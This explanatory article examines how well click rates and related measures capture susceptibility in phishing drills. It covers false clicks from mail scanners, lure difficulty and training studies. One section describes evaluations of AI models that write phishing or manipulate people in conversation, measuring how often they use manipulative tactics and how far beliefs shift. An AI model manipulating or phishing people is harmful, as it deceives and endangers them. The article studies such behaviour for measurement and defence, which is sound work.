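# How well click rates and similar measures capture susceptibility to manipulation in phishing drills and AI social-engineering tests

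## What phishing drills and AI manipulation tests try to measure

Phishing is fraud in which an email or text poses as something trustworthy so that the recipient will give away a password, open a harmful file or send money. Many organisations run phishing drills, or phishing simulations, in which they send harmless imitations to their own staff to see how they react. More recently, AI developers and outside researchers have run similar tests in which a language model writes the message or holds the conversation, and the testers look at its effect on people. In both, the testers observe an event, such as a click, a reply, a rating or a changed opinion, and infer from it how easily people can be manipulated.

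KnowBe4, a company that sells phishing drills and security training, describes on its support pages how a drill works. The client organisation picks the message, called a lure, and the platform puts a different web address in each copy so that it can trace each visit to one recipient. When someone visits the address, the server logs a click, and the software updates the recipient's personal risk score and a figure KnowBe4 calls the Phish-prone Percentage. If a wary employee forwards the email to the IT team and a technician opens the link to inspect it, the click counts against the employee. Administrators can delete such clicks by hand if they learn of them.

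A phishing drill gives the organisation a percentage, which KnowBe4's *How We Calculate Phish-prone Percentages* defines as the share of employees likely to fall for phishing or other social engineering (tricking people rather than breaking into machines). It adds that this figure is sometimes called the click rate. A KnowBe4 (2025) press release put the worldwide average before training at 33.1% and presented the percentage as a sign of an organisation's overall susceptibility. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a count of visits to web addresses.

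### From delivery to compromise

Several things have to happen before a phishing message does harm. A mail system delivers it. The recipient opens it, notices or overlooks the details that might give it away, and judges whether it is genuine. The recipient then clicks the link and types a password or other data into the page that opens. Finally, the attacker uses the password or a malicious program runs, and the attacker gains control of an account or a machine. A drill records some of these steps, and the people running it have to infer the others.

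| Link in the chain | What the organisation can record | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The mail system accepts the message | Number delivered |
| Opening | A tiny tracking image loads, or the mail program marks the message as read | Open rate |
| Noticing | Nothing | None in a drill |
| Judging | Nothing directly; a report to the security team is a sign of suspicion | Reporting rate |
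| Clicking | A visit to the recipient's own web address | Click rate |
| Submitting data | An entry on the page behind the link | Submission rate |
| Compromise | Nothing in a drill; incident records in a real attack | Number of incidents |

The click rate is the number of recorded link visits divided by the number of recipients. "Recipients" may mean everyone on the mailing list, everyone the email reached, or everyone who opened it, and a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which. The submission rate is the share who enter data, and the reporting rate is the share who alert the security team.

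Real logs are less complete than the table. In the first drill of *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), twenty people (26%) clicked and thirteen (17%) entered data, while the tracking image loaded for "at least 6%". People have to open an email before they can click on it, so the image must have missed most of the openings. Nine employees also asked the support team whether the message was real, but a reporting rate would include them only if the organisation counted questions as reports. Microsoft's drill platform has a similar gap. According to its documentation, *Reports for Attack simulation training*, its figures omit any message that an employee flags with a non-Microsoft tool.

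*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger record, 17 drills sent to 19,341 university employees. Across all drills, employees clicked in 12.47% of messages and reported 5.62%. The open rate was 35.15% and the submission rate 2.99%, but the platform measured these in only some of the drills. Dividing clicks by opens doesn't give the share of openers who clicked, because the two rates come from different sets of drills. The same employee may also count as both a clicker and a reporter, by clicking, having second thoughts and then reporting the message.

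Data on the later steps is also incomplete. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a large long-term study, the company did not record whether employees opened the emails. For data-protection reasons, it also did not record whether the passwords they entered were valid, so the data cannot distinguish an employee who typed nonsense to see what would happen from one who gave away a real password. For lures with an attachment, the company could see when someone enabled macros (small programs inside a document), but not when someone opened the file without enabling them.

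Some people click to find out whether a message is genuine, so their judgement comes after the click. A click rate counts them together with people who never had a doubt. *The Phishing Funnel Model* (Abbasi, Dobolyi and colleagues, 2021) also places judgement after the visit, dividing an encounter with a fraudulent website into visiting, browsing, considering the site legitimate and intending to transact. Abbasi and colleagues tested the model on 1,278 employees of two organisations over twelve months and concluded that predicting all the stages together works better than focusing on one action.

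A click on a phishing email does not always lead to an infection. *Phishing attacks*, a guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a real case in which attackers sent 1,800 emails with a fake invoice carrying malicious software to a financial company of about 4,000 people. A filter stopped 1,750 of them, and employees clicked on 14 of the 50 that reached inboxes, a click rate of 28% of delivered messages or 0.8% of sent ones. In 13 of those 14 cases, the software failed to launch as intended because the machine was up to date. One copy installed itself, but security staff caught it trying to contact its operator, and the clean-up took a few hours. The filter and the software updates prevented most of the possible infections, and neither has anything to do with how gullible the staff were.

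### Susceptibility and what stands in for it

From here on, susceptibility means a person's tendency, across messages and occasions, to do what the sender of a manipulative message wants. Researchers cannot observe this tendency directly, so they need a proxy measure, which is an observable event or score that stands in for it. In a phishing drill, the click is the proxy.

Researchers do not fully agree on what kind of tendency susceptibility is. For *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review), Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022) searched two decades of literature, found 4,323 papers and kept the 45 that met their criteria. They sorted the influences in these papers by how long they last. Knowledge, age, personality and habits are stable over the long term. Other influences, such as the number of emails waiting or the device in use, last for one session at the inbox.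 The shortest-lived apply to a single message and include its wording, its look and the effort a person puts into reading it. If the long-term influences dominate, it makes sense to speak of susceptible people. If the others do, the same employee may be easy to deceive on a busy day but hard to deceive later that week. Zhuo and colleagues found that research had concentrated on the long-term influences and the message itself, and had largely neglected the session.

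The findings Zhuo and colleagues collected often conflict. Studies of the standard personality traits contradicted one another. Two experiments linked a heavy email load to worse handling of phishing, while another found that people with more email were less susceptible. Zhuo and colleagues suspect that differences in method explain part of this. Drills test people during their real work but yield only a few observations per person. Sorting experiments yield far more data because participants judge a prepared set of emails, about 40 on average. But participants know they are in a study and may be more careful than usual, or less careful because nothing is at stake. Six of the 45 papers relied on questionnaires alone. Researchers also define susceptibility differently. For Zhuo and colleagues it ends with the decision to engage with something beyond the email, whereas Abbasi and colleagues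 are interested in what happens on the website.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluation has the same difficulty. They borrow a scheme from political science that separates a loose idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it and the resulting measurements. For a drill, the loose idea is being easy to fool, the definition is the one given above, the instrument is the lure together with the tracked link and the counting rule, and the measurement is a figure such as 26%. Separating these shows what a dispute is about. Whether the server counts only human visitors is a question about the instrument, but engineering can't settle whether typing in a password belongs to susceptibility, because that is a question about the definition.

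Four further terms describe how good a proxy is. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same person gives the same result. A reliable drill would pick out much the same employees in March and in September. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the trait it is meant to reflect. A click rate has less construct validity when it includes visits by mail-scanning software (automated fetches) or clicks by employees who recognized the message as fake but were curious. Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure predicts the outcome of interest. For a drill to have it, the people who click would have to be the ones who later lose their passwords to criminals. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings and messages. For example, a university's results with a fake parcel notice would have to help predict how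 a hospital's staff respond to fake payroll notices. Wallach and colleagues argue that anyone who uses an instrument in a new context must examine its validity again.

Not clicking is ambiguous too. The employee may be good at telling fraudulent mail from legitimate mail, which researchers measure as discrimination (d′), or may distrust all mail, which they measure with a separate statistic, response bias (c).

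### Ranking people, comparing lures, estimating risk

Organisations use click rates for three purposes. The first is to rank people, to decide who needs training or, in some workplaces, who faces consequences. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, lists repercussions for individual clickers among the purposes of drills. The second is to compare lures, to learn which kind of message works best on their staff. The third is to estimate the organisation's risk, often to defend a budget. Steves, Greene and Theofanos report in *A Phish Scale* that security chiefs worry about high or variable click rates because they must justify training to people who doubt that it works. Microsoft's platform supports all three uses from one set of logs. It lists "repeat offenders", by default those who fail two drills in a row, and gives each lure a predicted compromise rate based on past results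 across its customers. Although drills don't put accounts in danger, it also charts an "actual compromise rate" as a sign of the organisation's readiness.

A measure can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Suppose that 2,000 employees are all equally susceptible, and that chance alone determines who clicks on a given day. The organisation sends one lure to a random half and gets a click rate of 10%, then sends another lure to the other half and gets 20%. The difference between the lures is reliable, since its standard error is only about 1.6 percentage points. But the same data can't be used to rank employees by susceptibility, because the 300 who clicked were no more susceptible than the rest.

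Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain why this happens with well-established psychological tasks. When psychologists study differences between individuals, they call a measure reliable if it ranks people consistently, and they often express this with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{error variance} + \text{variance between sessions}}$$

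If people hardly differ, the numerator is close to zero, and so is the reliability, however carefully the experimenter works. In an experiment that compares conditions, it helps if people respond alike, because the effect of the condition is then easier to see. However, *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that low reliability also weakens comparisons between groups of people, which would include two departments.

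Estimating risk requires more information than either of the other uses, including which lures attackers send, how many get past the filter and what a click leads to. The click rate measures none of these. A low rate may also reflect the choice of lures rather than people's ability to resist phishing. Steves and colleagues mention lures that were too easy to spot, irrelevant to most people's work, or similar to earlier ones.

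Organisations therefore have to decide what they want to know before they design a test, as NPSA's *Don't take the bait* (2017), a short guide from Britain's protective security authority, advises. To compare groups of staff, the guide says, they should send everyone the same email over the same period. To see whether a campaign changed anything, they should send closely similar emails to the same people before and after it. To compare types of email, they should change one feature of the message and keep everything else as constant as they can.

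### Tests of AI models

In a phishing drill, an organisation keeps the message fixed to learn about its staff. Testers of an AI model instead use people's responses to learn about the model. Four types of test are common.

Field trials send AI-written phishing messages to real inboxes, usually alongside human-written ones, and count clicks. University groups and security companies run most of these trials to find out what attackers stand to gain from the technology. In rating studies, people or other models score how convincing or manipulative a model's output is. Tests with simulated targets use a second language model as the victim, which makes them cheap enough for developers to repeat with each new model. In conversation studies, participants chat with the model, and researchers record what the participants believe and do afterwards.

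A large example of the last type comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated an opinion or preference on a numerical scale, went through at least five exchanges with the model, and rated it again. They could then act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity) and how far people's beliefs or actions changed (efficacy). They call both measures proxies for harm, because no ethics board would let them seriously harm participants. Phishing drills use proxies for a similar reason, since organisations won't actually steal from their employees. The researchers are sceptical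 of simulated targets, arguing that such a test is only as realistic as its simulation and that manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their mind.

These results inform decisions about releasing and regulating models. Akbulut and colleagues supplied the manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card (its public fact sheet) and in Google's report on the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for dangerous capabilities. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. To tell whether a new model is more manipulative than the last one, a developer needs to compare them under equal conditions, while a regulator applying Article 5 needs to estimate harm outside the laboratory. A shift on an opinion scale is much further from that harm than a click on a phishing link is from a stolen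 password.

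## How software produces clicks that no person made

A click rate is based on visits to web addresses, and both people and software make these visits. Mail filters, antivirus programs and link previews open links, and a drill platform may record their visits as clicks by employees.

### What the server sees

*What You See is Not What You Get* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2023) describes how GoPhish, an open-source program that a large organisation used for its drill, records opens and clicks. Like KnowBe4's platform, GoPhish gives each recipient an anonymous ID and writes it into the link. It also writes the ID into the address of an invisible image. When a mail program displays the message, it requests the image from the GoPhish server, and the server logs an open. The server logs a click when it receives a request for the page behind the link.

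The server records the time of each request, the IP address (the number of the network connection it came from) and the user-agent string, a line of text sent by the requesting program with its name and version. The ID shows which copy of the email the link came from. None of this shows that the recipient, or anyone else, clicked the link.

Mailing lists provide good evidence, independent of phishing drills, that software opens links in emails without anyone clicking. Many newsletters carry an unsubscribe link in the header, a part of the email that mail programs process and readers rarely see. Anti-spam software often fetched every address it found there, which unsubscribed people who had done nothing. To protect their subscribers, senders added a confirmation page, assuming that only a person would press its button. Levine and Herkula (2017), in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List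 Email Headers*, set out an internet standard, RFC 8058, to deal with these accidental unsubscriptions. They write that a sender has "no mechanical way" to tell a request by anti-spam software from one by a person.

The standard solves the problem by making one-click unsubscribing use a request that submits data instead of fetching a page, and mail software must not send that request without the user's consent. A drill can't use this solution, because a person who clicks a link in an email sends the same simple request for a page as a scanner does. The standard also covers only links in the header, whereas a drill puts its link in the body of the message. But CSA's *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017), a note from a mail-industry body, describes anti-spam software as often checking every web link for malicious content.

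### Software that opens links

Microsoft says that Safe Links, part of its security package for business email, scans links before delivery, and that the recommended settings hold the message until the scan has finished. By default, Safe Links also rewrites each link so that a click goes through Microsoft's servers, which check the address again before the browser continues to the page. Some of these checks only compare the address with a list of known malicious ones, so they send no request to the drill's server. If an address has no established reputation, however, Safe Links "detonates" it by opening the page in an isolated environment (a sandbox) to see what happens. The drill's server then receives a request much like the one a click produces.

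A scan that follows a person's click barely distorts click figures, since the person did click and a platform can count each person once. Scans distort the figures mainly when the recipient never clicked. Microsoft's *Attack simulation training deployment considerations and FAQ* describes how this can happen when an employee replies to a drill message or forwards it. Safe Links treats the new copy as ordinary mail and may open its link to check it. The link carries the employee's ID, so the platform logs a click by that employee.

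Reporting a message can also cause a false click to be recorded. Some organisations collect reported messages in a special mailbox. Microsoft warns that if they don't exempt this mailbox from scanning, the platform may assign remedial training to people who reported the drill. In a support-forum thread, *Attack Simulation Training treating reporting junk as clicked message link* (2024), an administrator describes colleagues who insisted that they had reported a message as junk without clicking. The administrator then reported a drill message as junk and was logged as having clicked. This is one person's test on one system, but it fits the mechanism Microsoft describes.

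Microsoft also names Outlook add-ins, antivirus programs, other companies' mail filters and the automated routines that security teams use to sort reported mail. In a 2024 version of the page, Microsoft suggested that another company's filter might be the cause when administrators see clicks from users "who insist they didn't click". *False clicks origin & explanation*, a help page from the training company Wizer, also lists email previews. Phone users have to press and hold a link to see where it leads, as Zhuo and colleagues point out, and on some phones this also loads a preview of the page, so a user who checks a link as a precaution can be recorded as having failed the drill.

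AI assistants that handle email, and browser agents (AI programs that operate web pages for a user), make it harder to separate clicks from automated fetches. If an employee asks an agent to deal with the morning's mail and it opens the link in a drill message, the visit is weak evidence of how well the employee recognises fraud, because they never judged the message. But they chose to delegate that judgement, and in a real attack the agent's visit could do as much damage as their own. Whether to count it depends on the definition of susceptibility. If the agent runs in the employee's own browser, the log will show their usual IP address and browser, so the agent's visits will be hard to filter out.

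### Software that loads images

Mail programs that load images in advance distort the open rate. Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* describes a setting, Protect Mail Activity, that downloads images and other remote content in the background "regardless of whether you engage with the email". Apple's *Change Privacy settings in Mail on Mac* specifies that this happens when a message arrives, not when someone views it. Apple also routes the requests through two separately run relays, so the sender doesn't learn the recipient's IP address. If the setting works as described, a drill platform will count as opened nearly every message sent to a user who has it switched on.

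Apple Mail's "Protect Mail Activity" setting may not always load images before a person opens the message. Cardwell, in *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, tested it on two iPhones and found that images stayed unloaded for hours, then loaded the moment he opened the message. He says he reported this to Apple in early 2025 and that Apple closed the case, replying that the feature worked as expected. He acknowledges that his type of mail account or his country may be the cause. His result is too narrow to overturn Apple's account, but it means a tester can't be sure whether a person or the program caused an open from Apple Mail.

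Background loading may have inflated the number of opens in the drill that Zhuo and colleagues studied. For 1,262 people, they couldn't tell which device had opened the email, mainly because Apple Mail and some other programs hide it. In this group 5% clicked, compared with 14% of those who opened the message on an identified computer and 19% of those on an identified phone or tablet. Background loading could explain this gap, because it adds people who never saw the message to the count of openers. But the groups may also differ in other ways, and the researchers had already tried to remove requests from mail companies' own servers.

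Earlier research could rely more on tracking images. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) used one to record who opened a test email, which carried a security warning for half of the participants. Among those who opened the email, 32 of 86 people clicked when it had the warning (37.2%) and 46 of 94 clicked when it did not (48.9%). If mail software had preloaded the image for 50 more people in each group who never opened the email, the same clicks would have given rates of 23.5% and 31.9%.

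### Opens and clicks that leave no record

Software also hides what people do. Outlook blocks automatic image downloads from the internet by default, so someone can read a drill message there without being recorded as opening it. The web-based mail service in the organisation that Zhuo and colleagues studied had the same default. Apple's *If you see 'Unable to load remote content privately'* explains that if Mail can't load images privately, for instance because the device is on a VPN (a service that reroutes its internet traffic), it doesn't load them until the user gives permission. Such blocking probably explains why more people clicked than loaded the tracking image in the company study described earlier.

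Open rates are therefore too high in some mail programs and too low in others. A design team on Macs may appear to open everything while an accounts team on Outlook appears to ignore its mail, even though both teams read the same messages.

Drills can also fail to record real clicks. Microsoft warns that Google Chrome blocks some of its drill addresses with a "Deceptive site ahead" page, while Microsoft's own browser, Edge, does not. Firewalls and other network filters occasionally stop the request too. In either case, the server has no click to log. Drills record even less about attachments. Three of the eight lures in *Phishing in Organizations* carried one, and the researchers had to use the number of people who enabled macros as the number of clicks. They acknowledge that this is an underestimate. It makes attachments look less tempting than links.

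### How the errors change the click rate

A simple model shows how much these errors matter. Let $p$ be the true click rate, the share of recipients who really click. Let $s$ be the probability that the platform records a click when a person makes one, and $f$ the probability that it records a click for a person who makes none. The clickers contribute $sp$ to the recorded rate $q$, and the non-clickers contribute $f(1-p)$:

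$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if $s$ is larger than $f$, meaning that a click makes a record more likely.

Suppose the platform records every real click ($s = 1$) and wrongly records a click for 8% of non-clickers ($f = 8\%$). A department with a true click rate of 10% then has a recorded rate of $0.10 + 0.08 \times 0.90 = 17.2\%$, and a department with a true rate of 5% has a recorded rate of $0.05 + 0.08 \times 0.95 = 12.6\%$. The first department's true rate is twice the second's, but its recorded rate is only about 1.4 times as high.

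False clicks distort the difference in percentage points much less than the ratio. The difference is multiplied by $s - f$, which here reduces it from 5 points to 4.6. An organisation that reports "half as many clicks" will therefore be less accurate than one that reports a fall in points. Missed clicks have the opposite effect, because they shrink the difference but leave the ratio unchanged. If the platform records 80% of real clicks and no false ones, the two departments appear at 8% and 4%, which is still two to one.

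All of this assumes the errors are the same on both sides of the comparison. When $f$ differs between the two sides, it can create, hide or reverse a difference. The examples below keep $s$ at 1.

| Comparison | True click rates | False-click probability $f$ | Recorded click rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally careful departments with different mail filters | 5% and 5% | 2% and 10% | 6.9% and 14.5% |
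| A careless department without scanning and a careful one with it | 10% and 5% | 0% and 8% | 10.0% and 12.6% |
| One department before and after the IT team exempts drills from scanning | 10% and 10% | 8% and 0% | 17.2% and 10.0% |
| One department before and after training that also teaches people to report | 10% and 5% | 10% and 30% | 19.0% and 33.5% |

In the third case, the recorded click rate falls by more than 40% even though nobody has learned anything. A company that turned on its exemptions between the first and second drills could easily credit the drop to its training.

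The last case assumes that 10% of non-clickers report the message before the training and 30% afterwards, and that each report triggers a scan that the platform logs as a click. The training halves the true click rate and triples reporting among non-clickers, which is an excellent result, but the recorded click rate rises from 19% to 33.5%. Real platforms won't all be this badly configured, but even a milder version of this error would make a useful campaign look less effective than it was.

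False clicks have worse consequences for individuals than for departments. With a true rate of 5% and an $f$ of 8%, about 60% of the people on the list of clickers did not click. Requiring two failures in a row, as Microsoft's "repeat offenders" list does by default, helps only if false clicks occur at random. Among 2,000 employees who never click, an $f$ of 8% would then put about 13 on the list. If the false clicks come from an add-in on the same 160 computers each time, all 160 employees will be on it. Their results will look consistent from drill to drill, which would raise the drill's measured reliability.

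False clicks also distort research on training. In the university drills that Hydari and colleagues analysed, a click led to a page with advice on phishing, so they counted each click as exposure to that page. If a scanner opened the link, the employee never saw the advice. Any such cases would put untrained people into the trained group and make the effect of the training harder to measure.

Using the formula requires knowing $s$ and $f$. Testers can estimate $f$ by sending the drill to mailboxes that nobody reads. If 16 out of 200 such mailboxes produce a click, the estimate is 8%, with a 95% margin of roughly 4 points either way. For a recorded rate of 12.6%, the formula then gives a true rate between about 1% and 9%, a range too wide to tell a careful workforce from a rather careless one. Nobody forwards or reports messages from an unattended mailbox, so this method also can't measure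 the scans that those actions trigger. Preventing or removing false clicks makes more sense than subtracting an estimate of them afterwards.

### Exempting the drill from scanning

The most direct remedy is an allowlist, which lets the drill through the mail system untouched. Microsoft's *Configure the advanced delivery policy for third-party phishing simulations* explains how to set one up. The administrator enters the drill's sending domain and IP address. Microsoft's filters then take no action on these messages, Safe Links doesn't open their links to test them when someone clicks, and reporting a message with Outlook's built-in button doesn't trigger a scan.

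An allowlist covers only the software that uses it. Other companies' filters, add-ins and antivirus programs need their own exemptions, and none of these affects a preview on a phone or an image Apple Mail has loaded in advance. Microsoft's exemption can also fail when mail takes a complicated route, such as into Microsoft's system, out to a company's own servers and back. The system then can't identify the original sender's IP address.

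Microsoft advises against solving this by adding the company's own servers to the list. Doing so would let any outsider who impersonated the drill's domain get past the spam filter.

### Sorting the log afterwards

Where scanning has already happened, analysts use the details of each request to try to tell people from software. Zhuo and colleagues looked up who owned each IP address and removed opens and clicks that came from hosting companies or the makers of mail programs. They did this because some requests occur before an email reaches the inbox and some mail services load content through their own servers. This rule can delete a real click, because an employee who works through a VPN or a remote desktop may appear to be in a data centre. It also misses visits made by an antivirus program on an employee's laptop, because the program uses the employee's own connection.

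The researchers also dropped 27 people with more than 20 recorded actions, 22 who had clicked from several mail programs, anyone who had opened the message in web-based mail, and every click without a matching open. The drill had gone to 12,639 addresses, and 2,375 openers and 285 clickers remained after the cleaning. The researchers acknowledge that some of the clicks without an open were probably real, because no open is recorded when a person's mail program blocks images. The figure of 285 is therefore a poor estimate of how many people in the organisation clicked. It is more useful for the study's purpose of comparing three ways of displaying the link, because recipients were assigned to these at random and the cleaning should affect all three about equally.

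A click logged before the email was opened may also have come from software. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company*, mentioned earlier, shows a log with this order. Gamisch and Pöhn, who ran the study, attribute it to the mail provider's spam filter. They assume that such filtering may have distorted both their click and open figures, and note that someone can review and adjust the values by hand. But a real click can also be logged first, if the recipient clicks while images are blocked and loads them later. Manual corrections also risk bias, since the person making them usually knows which group is expected to do better.

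User-agent strings reveal automated visits when the software identifies itself accurately. In *Emerging Phishing Trends and Effectiveness of the Anti-Phishing Landing Page*, Gupta and Kumaraguru (2014) analysed about 3.6 million visits to a warning page that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group, offered to replace phishing sites that had been shut down. Browsers accounted for 60% of the visits and crawlers, such as the programs that collect pages for search engines, for 23%. The crawler figure shows how much of a log of supposed victims can come from software, but it isn't an estimate of $f$ for a drill, because a drill's links normally exist only in private emails.

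Gupta and Kumaraguru ignored every phishing URL with five or fewer visits, to exclude visits by companies that shut down phishing sites. This removed 62% of the URLs but less than 1% of the visits, so most of the crawler traffic must have remained. They then treated each IP address as a person. Of 3,359 IP addresses that appeared in both January and April, 46% made fewer visits in April, and they concluded that the page had taught people to avoid phishing. Random variation could easily produce a share like that, and fewer visits from a crawler would not be evidence of learning.

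A scanner's makers may also disguise it as an ordinary browser, because criminals can program a phishing site to show harmless content to visitors that look like security software.

Timing mainly helps identify scans made at delivery. Microsoft suggests suspecting a filter if a click comes within seconds of delivery from an IP address that doesn't belong to Microsoft, the company or the user. Discarding all clicks made within seconds of delivery would also remove those of people who were looking at their inbox when the email arrived, and these may be the hastiest clickers. It would miss scans triggered by a user reporting the email, which can come hours later. Barracuda, another seller of drills, combines such clues into a "machine click score" that administrators can use to remove clicks. The score is still a guess about each click, and a stricter threshold removes more real clicks along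 with the false ones.

### Making the visitor prove to be human

To distinguish software from people, testers can add a decoy link that readers can't see, for instance because it has no visible text. Software that fetches every address in the message will request the decoy too, so the analyst can discount the other click from the same source. The method misses programs that open only some links or only the one that a user has selected. It can also mark a real person as software if a mail program displays the message as plain text and makes the decoy visible. If a scanner and the employee both open the real link, discarding everything recorded for that recipient would also discard the employee's click.

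The other option, which newsletter senders chose, is to require an action on the page behind the link. A drill that counts only people who enter a password excludes nearly all scanners. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a field study at a company, counted clicks and password entries separately, so automated visits that inflated the click count would mostly not affect the password count.

A count of password entries misses people who click, look at the page and leave. An attack that exploits the browser might already have succeeded against them, even though they kept their password. To measure clicks alone, a tester could put a neutral "continue" button on the page, although this would still miss anyone who closes the page at once. In the model, the button reduces $f$ but also lowers $s$. It is less effective at screening out browser agents, which can press buttons and fill in forms.

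Testers can also ask people what they did. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a trial of AI-written phishing, the researchers logged the time of each click and asked participants who had clicked to explain why in their own words. They put the same questions to participants who hadn't clicked about a week after the emails went out. A sensible answer is strong evidence that a person clicked. A missing answer is only weak evidence that software did, because embarrassed or busy people may not reply. People may also be more likely to deny clicking when their employer asks than when a researcher does.

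## How the lure, the timing and the denominator move the click rate

Even when a drill platform has removed every automated fetch and its log contains only clicks by people, the click rate can rise or fall more than tenfold without any change in how susceptible the staff are. The rate also depends on which lure the organisation sends, when it sends it and whom it counts as a recipient.

### Ten lures, one workforce

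UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, ran eight months of phishing drills in 2023, using ten lures. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed the results for 19,789 active, full-time employees. The provider had randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four of them, people who clicked saw a training page, of a different kind for each group. In the control group, they saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. The provider also split every group into four tracks, which received the lures in different orders.

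A message about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.82% of its recipients, and one about vacation policy got 30.80%. Rates also differed between messages on similar themes, as one about the enrolment period, which also concerned employee benefits, got only 7.62%. The table compares the control group with the four training groups on six of the lures. The right-hand column is a simple average of the training groups.

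| Lure | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Docusign document | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of lure changes the click rate by up to 29 percentage points, while training changes it by at most 3. Across all ten lures, the training groups' click rate was 1.7 points lower on average. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, training reduced the odds of a click by 9.5%, which is statistically significant but small. They found no significant link between clicking and how recently someone had taken the provider's annual security course.

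If the provider had sent everyone the vacation message in January and the password message in October, its click rate would have dropped from about 31% to 2%, and the provider could easily have credited the training. Ho and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies in which click rates fell over time. Without an untrained group for comparison, nobody can tell whether people learned or the later lures were weaker.

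Vendors report even larger gaps between lures. TechRadar's *Watch out — these are the phishing scams experts say are most likely* reports an analysis by the security company Kaspersky of data volunteered by users of its drill platform. Healthcare and insurance lures had an average click rate of 28%, but one of them, a sanitary inspection report, reached 92%. Gifts and promotions averaged 24%, but an invitation to wear a national football shirt and win a prize reached 66%. These are a vendor's figures from self-selected clients, and the article gives no sample sizes, so the 92% may come from a single small drill. The figures don't reliably measure how much click rates vary within a topic, but they illustrate why an organisation that replaces one lure with another on the same topic may not be repeating the same test.

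### Rating a lure before sending it

To interpret a click rate, an organisation needs to know how hard the lure was to detect, preferably using evidence beyond the click rate. The Phish Scale, which Steves and colleagues developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates this difficulty from the message and its audience.

Raters begin by counting cues, which are observable features that might reveal that the message is phishing. The list covers errors such as misspellings, technical signs such as an odd sender address, and visual signs such as an outdated logo. It also includes language such as threats or a generic greeting, and common tactics such as limited-time offers or posing as someone in authority. Raters add up every instance and classify the total as few, some or many. Recipients have fewer chances to become suspicious when a message contains fewer cues.

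The raters then judge premise alignment, or how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. An unpaid invoice, for example, fits the job of someone who pays invoices. Steves and colleagues cite earlier workplace research in which people whose work matched the story focused on what made the email convincing and ignored or discounted what was suspicious, while people whose work didn't match were more likely to notice what was wrong.

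The last step is to look up the combination in a table:

| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

The original version used the labels "least", "moderately" and "very difficult". Steves and colleagues avoided "easy" because they expected almost any premise to fit at least a few recipients, who would not find the message easy to detect.

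They also meant premise alignment to count for more than cues, but the table gives it only slightly more weight. If you score each dimension from 1 to 3, with 3 for few cues and for strong alignment, the sum of the two scores determines the difficulty in every case but one. The exception is a total of 3, which is "medium" if the alignment is medium and "easy to medium" if it is weak.

The scale counts all cues equally, which Steves and colleagues saw as something to improve later. One reason to improve it is time pressure, which the scale counts as a cue that makes a lure easier to detect. In *Avoiding the Hook*, a study of 144 lures at a Swiss university, Sutter, Bozkir and colleagues (2022) found that an urgent tone was the most important feature in a model that predicted how many people would click. They concluded that urgency makes people more vulnerable. If so, the scale rates urgent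 lures as easier to detect even though urgency makes people more likely to click.

### Testing the scale at a fintech company

In *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested the scale on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. They randomly assigned 6,023 to training videos with a quiz, 6,026 to the same videos plus interactive exercises, and 462 to a control group that got no training until after the study. Each employee then received one of nine lures. Two of the company's security specialists had rated the lures independently, and a third had reviewed their ratings.

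The click rate was 7.0% for easy lures, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. These results support the scale, but only nine emails were tested. The sample of 12,511 employees leaves little doubt that click rates differed between these three sets of emails, but it is weaker evidence that the scale works for phishing emails in general. One unusually effective lure could account for much of the gap, since three lures sent equally often, with click rates of 31%, 7% and 7%, would also average 15%.

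In the fintech experiment, training had no significant overall effect across the difficulty levels (p = 0.450). The click rate was 9.8% in the control group and 10.5% among trained employees. The company had to train most of its staff to meet compliance rules, which kept the control group small. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower among trained employees to one 3.5 points higher. The 1.7-point benefit at UC San Diego Health falls within that interval, so the two results don't conflict. The fintech experiment makes a large benefit unlikely, but it had too few untrained employees to distinguish a small benefit from none.

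Training may also work differently on different lures. Employees who had only watched the videos clicked more often than the control group on easy lures (by 4.5 percentage points) and medium lures (by 7.3), but less often on hard ones (by 5.2). Rozema and Davis say this pattern is not statistically significant, although the p-value they report, 0.014, is below the usual threshold of 0.05. A finding this surprising needs more data than the control group provides. If that group received the same mix of lures as everyone else, only about 84 of its members got a medium one.

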